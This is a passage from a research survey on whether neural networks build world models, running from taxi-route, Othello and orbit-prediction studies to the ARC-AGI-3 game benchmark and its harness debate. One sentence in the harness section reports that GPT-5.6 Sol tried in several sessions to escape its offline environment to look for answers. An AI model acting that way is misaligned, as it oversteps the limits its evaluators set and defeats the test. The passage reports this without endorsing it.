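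They therefore tested whole continuations. Let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations that are possible after a sequence $s$, and let $L^m(s)$ be the set in which the network gives every step at least a 1 per cent probability. If two sequences $s_1$ and $s_2$ end in the same state, then $L(s_1)=L(s_2)$, so a network with the right map should also have $L^m(s_1)=L^m(s_2)$. The compression test checks this for pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. If the sequences end in different states, some continuation must be possible after one and impossible after the other. The distinction test checks whether the network correctly identifies the continuations that are possible after only one of them.

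The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 for compression, where 1 is perfect. In the distinction test, it recognised only 20 per cent of the continuations that separated two states, and only 35 per cent of the distinctions it drew were real. Another network, trained on 91 million random routes, had almost perfect distinction scores but scored only 0.50 for compression. A pair of routes fails the compression test if the network treats even one of 30 sampled continuations differently for the two routes, so a low score means that inconsistencies are common among pairs of routes, not that most of the network's directions are wrong.

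The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes that the network trained on random routes had generated. They added a false street only when a route made no sense without one. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers above the real streets. Occasional errors do not explain this, because when the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate, the map came out much closer to the real one.

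Then they forced the networks to take detours. At each step, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one with a fixed probability, and the network had to continue from there. They did the same with the Othello network and another copy, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained on championship games. The table gives the percentage of routes or games that remained legal to the end.

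| Training data | No detours | 1% chance at each step | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Manhattan, random routes | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 |
| Othello, championship games | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 |
| Othello, random games | 100 | 99 | 97 | 99 |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 symbols. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of trips that long would include at least one. The network failed on 31 per cent of trips, so a single detour was apparently enough to ruin most of the trips that had one.

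The network trained on random routes is harder to interpret, because its implied map had impossible streets, yet it performed almost perfectly even when detours replaced half its turns. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always make a network fragile, at least for this task. The Othello network trained on random games showed no such inconsistency, scoring 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction. The one trained on championship games scored zero for compression.

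Expert games and shortest routes leave out most of the legal possibilities, so the networks trained on them had few examples of what happens after an odd move. They also had far less data. The championship network learned from about 112,000 games, against 20 million for the other. But quantity can't be the whole explanation. A third Manhattan network learned from 31 million routes that were shortest under varying traffic conditions, and with a 10 per cent chance of detours, still only 3 per cent of its routes were legal. The variety of the data seems to have mattered more, as it did for Bhatia's puzzle network.

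### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. In Newton's law, the force between two bodies is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits gets as far as Newton or stops with Kepler.

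They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a network with 109 million parameters (the numbers, mostly weights, that training adjusts) to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in the data that the predictions account for) above 0.9999.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a smaller set of examples, to predict the force on a planet. They reasoned that a network with a Newtonian model of orbits should learn this quickly, because the force is a simple function of quantities already in such a model. They first gave it the true forces for 1 per cent of the observations from our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

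Next, they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and looked for a law in its predictions. For this they used symbolic regression, in which a program tries out many formulas and returns the simple one that fits best. They repeated the search on five samples, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas. One was

$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1)),$$

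and another was $F \propto \sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$. Three of the five did not contain the distance at all.

A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so it can't be worked out from the planet's positions, which could make the task unfair. The researchers allowed for this by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. The masses don't change within a system, so the network only had to work out how the force varied with distance. The researchers also ran the same formula search on the predictions of a simple method, which had the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted each force from the two most similar examples. The search recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so it did not cause the network's failure.

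The strange formulas are good evidence that the network's force predictions did not follow any single law, but not that the network contained five theories of gravity. If a set of predictions follows no simple law, the program still has to return some formula, and a slightly different sample can easily lead to a different one.

### Kepler's model or Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. Before training, the network's internal codes for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than its codes for opposite edges of the solar system. The network had to learn from examples which intervals were close together, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover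 the coordinates from the trained network's codes, the best linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network that represents distances this poorly is unlikely to learn a law that depends on the square of the distance.

They trained new networks on coordinates given as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors to the inputs so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, $R^2$ was about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

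Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. For a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration caused by the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network with only two positions has to calculate that bend, which means calculating something equivalent to the force. A network with 100 positions can fit an ellipse and follow it round.

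The longer history also gave better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. Training for accurate prediction rewarded Kepler's method over Newton's, so it did not push the network toward the deeper law, and better predictions would not have shown that the network was getting closer to it.

Liu and colleagues show convincingly that transformers, the kind of network used in GPTs, can represent the force, but their reply is incomplete. They made the problem easier by using one planet and a sun of fixed mass, so that the force depended only on the planet's position. They also limited the network to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. Finally, their probe shows that the network represented the force, but not whether it could have used it for a new task.

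The ellipse is also a kind of world model, since we can use it to answer many questions about where a planet will be and when. Mitchell argues in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025) that "world model" has no rigorous definition and that researchers should ask what questions a given model should be able to answer.

### Five positions on a line

Vafa, Chang and colleagues also tested networks in a much simpler world, where it is easier to see how a network can predict well without representing the state. A marker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. At each step it can move left, move right or stay, but it can't move left from position 1 or right from position 5.

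From position 1, the sequence "right, right, left" takes the marker to 2, then 3, then back to 2. The sequence "right, stay, stay" also ends at 2. A system that represents the position should treat these two sequences alike, and differently from "right, right, stay", which ends at 3. But positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so a network that only has to predict the next legal move doesn't need to distinguish them. It can get a perfect score with three categories: left end, right end and everything in between.

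The researchers' test, which they call an inductive bias probe, looks for the categories that a network falls back on when it has little information. (Unlike the other probes, it does not look inside the network.) They gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 sequences labelled according to the state in which they ended. Then they recorded its predictions for other sequences, and repeated the whole procedure with 100 different sets of labels. If $\phi(x)$ is the state at the end of sequence $x$, and $\hat m(x)$ is the label the network predicts for it, the two scores are based on

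$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m(x)=\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = P\big(\hat m(x)\neq\hat m(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).$$

R-IB measures whether sequences that end in the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB measures whether sequences that end in different states get different ones. Both are necessary because a network that gave every sequence the same label would get a perfect R-IB but a very poor D-IB. Two different states will share a random label about half the time, so the researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what a network with no information would get.

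The table compares four networks. LSTM and Mamba-2 are alternatives to the transformer that process a sequence one step at a time and keep a running summary of the earlier steps. The untrained transformer learned only from the 100 labelled examples, without first learning to predict moves.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
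| Untrained transformer | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The three trained networks predicted legal moves every time on the line and more than 99 per cent of the time in Othello, so their prediction scores do not reveal these weaknesses. In Othello, learning to predict moves made the transformer worse at separating different boards, and its D-IB fell from 0.84 to 0.62. The researchers suspected that it was grouping boards by their legal moves, so they split the score in two. The transformer's D-IB was 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves, but only 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves. The other networks showed the same pattern in Othello and on the line.

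However, a good predictor must eventually separate positions 2 and 3, because two steps left are legal from position 3 but only one is legal from position 2. A transformer can delay this because it has access to the whole sequence at every step and can work out the position when it needs it. An LSTM has to keep the position in its running summary or lose it. This may be why the LSTM did so well on the line, but it can't be the full explanation, since the LSTM had the lowest scores of the trained networks in Othello.

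These networks did learn something reusable about the board. When the researchers trained the transformer to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a transformer that had never learned to predict moves. Training on moves also raised accuracy from 86 to 97 per cent in identifying whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half. Across the five types of network they tested, those with better inductive bias scores also tended to do better on such tasks, although five is too few to establish much.

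The earlier probe results are compatible with these. At an error rate of 1.7 per cent per square, only about a third of boards would have all 64 squares right if the errors were independent. When Vafa, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, the networks also often got it wrong, but in a way that left the legal moves unchanged. The Othello network holds a great deal of information about the board and uses it to choose legal moves, but it doesn't reliably base its answers on the board when it learns a new task from only a few examples.

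### Pulleys and text adventures

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave language models a task that psychologists use to study how people imagine machines. A pulley system reduces the force needed to lift a weight, and its mechanical advantage is the factor by which it does so. With an advantage of 4, a quarter of the force is enough. The models received no pictures, only code in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams.

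The true mechanical advantage was always a whole number from 1 to 5, so guessing randomly among those numbers would be right 20 per cent of the time. The best model, GPT-4o, was right 26 per cent of the time. The models' estimates mostly rose with the number of pulleys and were largely unaffected by irrelevant details such as the thickness of the rope. Judging by the number of pulleys is a sensible rule of thumb, because systems with more pulleys usually have a greater advantage, but it fails when some pulleys only change the rope's direction.

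Robertson and Wolff then asked the models which of two systems had the greater advantage when one worked and the other was a random jumble of the same parts. Four models chose the working system 81 per cent of the time on average. But when the useless system was neatly connected and transferred no force to the weight, the two models still available for testing were right only 51 per cent of the time. The models could recognise a jumble, but they apparently couldn't work out whether the rope transferred force to the weight.

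These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the result may not apply to current ones. Picturing a pulley system from drawing code is also hard, so some of the failures may have come from misreading the diagram rather than reasoning badly about it. Robertson and Wolff reported no human scores on the same code for comparison.

In *From Word to World* (ACL 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues found much more favourable results when they trained language models specifically to simulate a world. They used text environments, in which a player types an action, such as opening a drawer, and the computer describes what happens. The models were trained to write the next description in the computer's place. Two fairly small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, learned from 40,000 recorded sessions in each of three rule-governed environments and 70,000 in an online shop.

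Both trained models predicted the exact response more than 99 per cent of the time in ALFWorld, a household environment, and nearly 99 per cent of the time in SciWorld, an environment with simple science experiments. Much larger models that saw only three examples did worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77 per cent in ALFWorld and 73 per cent in SciWorld, and GPT-5 scored 67 and 49 per cent. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference in understanding, because a prediction had to match the expected wording exactly. With no examples, GPT-5 scored lower in both environments than the much weaker GPT-4o mini, which suggests that the scores depended heavily on guessing the right format.

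The taxi network also scored very well on single steps, so tests over whole sessions are more informative. Li, Wang and colleagues had other AI systems complete tasks inside the simulated world, then replayed their actions in the real environment. If the simulation was faithful, the replayed actions should succeed about as often as actions the same systems chose while working in the real environment. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio of the two success rates averaged between 0.91 and 0.96 in the three rule-governed environments. The household simulation also kept working when the researchers changed the room layout or introduced new types of room.

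In the online shop, the average ratio was only 0.67, because the simulation had to make up search results. When the researchers supplied real search results at the start, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. GPT-4o could also use the simulated shop to check whether a purchase was likely to be right before paying. With up to ten checks, its success rate in the real shop rose from 29 to 35 per cent.

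Varied training data helped here too. The recorded sessions all came from GPT-4o, so the simulations were less reliable for weaker systems that did things GPT-4o would rarely do. In one SciWorld experiment, GPT-4o mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 when the same number of training sessions came from four systems instead of one.

The team concluded that sufficiently trained models capture "coherent environment dynamics", which seems fair for the rule-governed environments. But they did not run the compression and distinction tests, so the models may still have inconsistencies like those in the implied map of Manhattan. They also gave the model a full description of the starting state in two of the environments, which users of language models can rarely do.

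### Small networks and large models

Small networks trained on one domain may tell us little about large general models. The orbit network learned only from coordinates, so it had no other data that representing forces would help it predict. A large language model has been trained on physics textbooks, worked problems and simulation code, where representing forces helps with thousands of different predictions. If varied data leads a network to form a coherent model, general text should do this better than championship Othello games. A large model can also write out the state of a problem as it works, or run a program to keep track of it, which the small networks could not do.

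Training on text may also teach a model how actions change the world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a record of someone acting in an environment alternates between actions and their results. Next-token training on such a record can therefore teach a model both what to do and how the world responds. The survey also notes that training directly on these records can improve a model's predictions of what actions will do, as it did in the text environments.

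All this weakens the inference from small networks to large ones, but the underlying problem remains, because next-token training rewards a network of any size for correct predictions, however it makes them. The small experiments can't show how often a network trained on far more varied material predicts well without a coherent model of the world, so researchers have to test large networks directly.

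Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2024 with logic puzzles about three people in three seats. It solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement. The researchers then gave it two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, and asked whether further statements were possible. GPT-4 passed this compression test in only 21 per cent of cases. In the rest, it accepted some statement after one set of clues and rejected it after the other. The taxi network showed the same kind of inconsistency, but GPT-4 is a large general model, though now several generations old.

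The orbit study also ran a small test on three more recent models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the others. The prompt described the planet and its sun but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most predictions were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover Newton's law from them.

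The task was easy in principle. The masses within one system stay the same, so the force multiplied by the square of the distance is constant, and one known value is enough to calculate all the others. Newton's law was certainly in the training data of all three models, so they failed to recognise that it applied. That is a weakness, since scientists often have to spot a familiar law in unlabelled data. But it differs from the failure of the orbit network, which did badly even after extensive training on forces, and five solar systems are too few to say much about how general the three models' failure was.

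In February 2025, Mitchell concluded that there was some evidence of world models in transformers trained on narrow domains, but no strong evidence yet that large language models develop abstract ones. Newer tests, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3, use rules invented for the test so that a large model can't rely on memorized answers.

*What Is a Theory Worth to an LLM Solver?* (November 2026) used unpublished mathematical rules for this purpose. Neither of the two models tested could state the hidden rules before seeing any problems, so they were not recalling them. After studying examples, the stronger model found a useful theory for one family of problems, came close for another and failed for a third. It did best on a classic theory included for comparison, but it may have recalled that one, since it sometimes named the mathematician John Conway before seeing any problems. It also did better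 when it proposed several theories and kept the one that worked best on problems set aside for checking. A strong model in late 2026 could therefore sometimes work out an unfamiliar structure from examples, which the orbit network did not manage with Newton's law.

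## Can current models work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment?

A person can often learn an unfamiliar puzzle game in a few minutes by pressing keys and watching what happens. The networks that learned Othello and the streets of Manhattan never had to do this, because they trained on huge numbers of games or routes before anyone tested them. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games released in March 2026, tests whether AI systems can learn an unfamiliar game as they play it. At launch, no leading model scored above about 0.5 per cent. In September one scored 99.9 per cent, and people still disagree about how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the software around it.

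### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, describes the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The instructions tell a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning or what the keys do.

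The designers used no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player needs only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and can collide. They also tried to make every game new. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

The score depends on how many actions a player uses. If the median person who finished a level needed $h$ actions and the AI system needed $a$, the system's score for that level is

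$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a cap slightly above 100 per cent. Taking twice as many actions as the median person therefore earns 25 per cent, and taking ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Later levels also count for more, with level 5 carrying five times the weight of level 1. In a game with seven levels, a perfect first level is worth only 1/28 of the total, or 3.6 per cent, so a model can finish several first levels and still score close to zero.

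ARC Prize says people can solve all the games, but this means only that at least two people out of a group of about ten finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished 145 of their 342 attempts at the public games, or 42 per cent. A score of 100 per cent is therefore much better than a typical person would get.

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests companies' models on another 55, the semi-private set, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The public games are easier, and developers can study them as long as they like. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100 per cent on the public set by replaying human moves. The official scores for models come only from the semi-private set.

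### A bucket of paint

In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs to find out why two of the strongest models of the time had scored so low on the semi-private set. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 only 0.18 per cent. The runs came from the public games, so ARC Prize could publish them. Its staff wrote out a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

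The most common failure was to make a correct local observation but never turn it into a correct general rule. In the game cd82, the player has a container of paint and must reproduce a target pattern shown in the top left corner by turning the container the right way round and then dipping it. Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth action that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another key applied the paint. It had both facts it needed but never combined them into a plan, and it scored zero. Eight of the 11 people who tried cd82 finished all six levels.

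GPT-5.5 mistook the same game for a sand simulation or for Flood-It, a puzzle about filling a board with one colour. Both models often confused a new game with an old one, including Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions testing the old game's rules. This resembles the shortcuts image classifiers take, because a superficial similarity determined what the model did next.

Sometimes a model passed a level without learning how the game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing things, but winning the first had made the wrong theory look right. Opus turned it into a new rule, that clicking on a target would fill it, and never recovered.

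ARC Prize also found that the two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory that was often false. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to act on it. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but continued to consider whether the game was Tetris, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

The evidence about GPT-5.5 is weaker because the model did not return its reasoning in the official test. ARC Prize had to run it again in a special mode where it was asked to describe what it was doing, and it may have played differently in that mode.

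### How much was lost memory?

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private set in July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous" because Sol excelled at programming and mathematics. OpenAI was puzzled too, since it had recently solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, with Sol.

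In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders traced much of the trouble to the harness, the software that gives a model its inputs, memory and tools. Sol reasons privately before it replies, and the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but without its earlier reasoning it had to work out the game again on every turn.

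The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. Each board has 4,096 cells, so even with one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 boards. In a long game, Sol would lose the observations it had used to work out the rules.

OpenAI changed two settings to keep Sol's earlier reasoning and to replace the deletions with compaction, in which the model summarises older material when the record gets too long. Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first.

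OpenAI had an interest in finding the fault outside its model, but the experiment is a good one because it used the same model and games in both conditions. It doesn't show how much each setting contributed. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on these games, so the two changes closed about 70 per cent of the gap between Sol and the average person, but they don't explain the rest.

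The finding also casts some doubt on the May analysis. GPT-5.5 repeatedly reopened questions it had nearly settled, as we would expect if it kept losing its earlier reasoning. But memory loss is a poor explanation for Opus 4.7's failure in ka59, where the model needed to drop a false theory it had carried from one level to the next.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard setup, with no company-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. This is reasonable for testing whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, but it is a poor test of how well the AI systems people actually use would do, because OpenAI's own products keep the model's reasoning.

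### Writing the rules as a program

The other big improvement of July came from having models write what they had learned as code. Zeng, Wang and colleagues introduced a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. With Schema, the model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes them, and tests the program against what has happened so far. If a prediction is wrong, the model revises the program. Once the predictions are good enough, the model can try out plans in the program before carrying them out in the environment.

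For cd82, such a program might store the direction of the container, change it when the player presses the rotation key, and use it to calculate where the paint goes. A simple search could then find a sequence of keys that produces the target. In May, Opus 4.7 had discovered what both keys do but never combined these findings, which it would have had to do to write a working program.

A program of this kind is a world model, which the AI system can use to predict and plan. If the program stores the full state, it will make the same predictions from that state no matter how the player reached it, unlike the taxi network, which treated the same intersection differently depending on the route that led there. The predictions can still be wrong, but the next observation may reveal the mistake.

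Schema scored 98.98 per cent on the public set with two Anthropic models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the developers' own figures. Whenever a game scored below 80, the harness played it again, either with Fable 5 in place of Opus 4.8 or with Sol at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better score, so a single attempt at each game would probably have scored lower. But second attempts at some games can hardly explain most of the gap between Sol's 95.35 per cent and the 13.3 per cent it scored on the same set in the official harness.

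Several other teams had similar success. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own public-set scores, lists a system called Retrodict at 99.9 per cent. Retrodict requires any proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history of the game before the model may take more actions based on it. But giving a model tools was not enough alone. In May, ARC Prize had tested a harness called OpenClaw, which had memory and could run code, but it scored only 5.2 per cent. Another system from that month, DreamTeam, built and revised a program of each game's rules, as Schema did, but scored 38.1 per cent at a cost of $18,000.

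By August, a strong model no longer needed to be told to write such programs. The developer Jeremy Berman put Claude Opus 5 in an ordinary coding environment with a command for taking actions and a log of what had happened. His prompt did not mention simulators, search programs or world models, according to 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test. Opus 5 scored 96.2 per cent on the public set and finished 24 of the 25 games in a single pass. It wrote 269 programs, including code for reading the board in every game, search functions in 23 games and a working simulator in only nine.

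Opus 5 therefore finished at least 15 games without a simulator. NVIDIA (2026) got a perfect score on the public set with the same model in a general-purpose agent system, and also chose not to build in a step for writing world-model programs. Many of the games apparently need only a partial world model, such as a few rules and a record of where things are. Opus 5 may also have represented more of a game in its reasoning than it wrote as code.

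### Astra's shorthand

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the clearest result on games that the public could not study. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the model's results on these semi-private games under two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, where a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9 per cent in the provider adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

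In the standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned. It scored 17.5 per cent when set to reason only a little and 62.7 per cent at the highest setting. In the provider adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every setting. Astra also did better in the standard harness with its private reasoning switched off (35.2 per cent) than with a little of it, possibly because it then had to reason in its visible reply, which the harness kept.

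Astra's notes are some of the best evidence that it was building models of the games. ARC Prize found that it invented a shorthand for each game's objects, rules and unfinished plans. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the turn and the player's position, load and direction. In another it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a mechanism by its colour. These notes, which Astra updated as it played, are very close to the table of objects and positions that Gary Marcus said a proper world model should resemble.

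ARC Prize can't see the private reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it doesn't know whether Astra's hidden reasoning looked like its notes. But Astra used so few actions that blind trial and error is very unlikely. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average, when run in the adapter at the highest reasoning setting. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems might solve the games but would need far more actions than people to explore them.

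Astra went further when it had access to a coding environment. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with its observations. That comparison matters most, because Opus 4.7 had failed in ka59 by keeping a theory that evidence from the game had already contradicted.

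By December, several companies' models had reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7 per cent. Scores on the standard harness still differ. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led on that harness with 81.2 per cent in the results the foundation released on 4 December, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3 per cent. The table shows the year's main semi-private scores, in per cent.

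| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.43 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 0.18 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | by August | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

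(The 97.7 per cent for Fable 5.2 presumably comes from the adapter, since its standard score was much lower.)

Not all models have made this progress. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, scored 2.8 per cent, and V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 5.8 per cent.

### Does the credit belong to the harness or the model?

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) offers one answer in its title, and there is a good case for it. Changing only the harness raised Astra's best score by 37 points. As early as March, ARC Prize had found a variant of one game, TR87, in which Opus 4.6 scored zero in the official setup and 97.1 per cent in a harness from Duke University. Opus 4.6 must already have had most of the ability it needed for that game, but the official test did not reveal it.

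Small models also benefit from a good harness. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry built around an open model that ran on a single graphics card without internet access. The system tries short batches of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed, the hypotheses it has ruled out and the programs it can reuse. It scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder also trained some versions of the model further, though never on the test games, and does not credit the score to any one component.

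NVIDIA similarly wrote that its system raised Opus 5 from a 30 per cent baseline to 100 per cent. But the 30 per cent is ARC Prize's score for the semi-private set, while the 100 per cent is for the easier public set. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public set and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private set, using the same harness for both, so some of the improvement NVIDIA reported probably came from switching to easier games.

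Comparisons of different models in the same harness give stronger evidence that the model itself matters. In the standard harness, the best semi-private score rose from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent between March and November. When Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8 to 30.2 per cent, ARC Prize attributed the lead to better logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 had started translating the games into algebra and working out equations for reflections. Berman also ran GPT-5.6 Sol in his coding environment, where it scored 73.7 per cent, compared with 96.2 per cent for Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol used about three times as many actions as Opus 5, and in seven of its 25 sessions it tried to escape the offline environment to look for answers.

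With their reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games and Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the harder semi-private ones. Restoring a model's memory did not teach it to work out rules, but it let a model that could already do so use what it had learned. The provider adapter contains no advice about the games, so Astra had to find the rules itself. Constantin's headline fairly describes the last 37 points of Astra's score, but not the first 62.7.

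Schema is a more difficult case, because its designers told the model to write down a theory and test it. Coming up with that method is a large part of what the benchmark was meant to measure. ARC Prize objected to specialised harnesses for this reason, and because they often worked on only some games. The Duke harness did very well on TR87, but Opus 4.6 scored zero with it on another game, BP35.

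In the same document, the foundation predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would end up inside the models, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning. Opus 5 wrote its own simulators in August, a month after Schema required models to do so, which fits the prediction. Tufa Labs, a team in ARC Prize's competition, even found that hand-made tools hurt its system. ARC Prize reported that the team's gains came from better base models and from using images as well as text.

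### What the games leave untested

These results suggest that an AI system doesn't need a model of a task in its weights if it can build one while it works. The network that learned to predict orbits had no usable law of gravity in its weights, so it predicted forces poorly. Astra's weights presumably held no model of any particular semi-private game either, but it could build one as text or code while it played, then reason from it. Its weights only had to contain the more general skill of noticing objects, proposing rules and checking them. If a system can keep notes and run programs, researchers who look for its model of the task inside the network may therefore miss the one it reasons from.

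It is harder to say how unfamiliar the games were by September. ARC Prize had deliberately made the semi-private games different from the public ones, but a developer could still have trained a model on thousands of generated games of the same general type. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for ARC puzzles in its reasoning, calling 3 green and 6 magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test's name. Outsiders can't check what Astra was trained on. If it was trained on similar games, its score would still mean something, because it had to work out the rules of each new game, but its skill might be narrower than it looks.

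The scoring also counts only actions inside a game. A model can reason at any length, or try a thousand moves in its own simulator, without losing points. This makes the score a sensible measure of how much experience a system needs, but it doesn't show how much computation the system uses. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

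ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. A key that rotates the container once will do so again under the same conditions, so a player can learn from one observation what would take many trials in a random environment. Mistakes also do little harm, because a player can restart a level. A company that gives an AI system an unfamiliar task can't usually offer these conditions. The same action may work on Monday and fail on Tuesday because a customer has changed their mind, and the company can't replay events to find out why.

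## How much do small changes to a problem still hurt performance?

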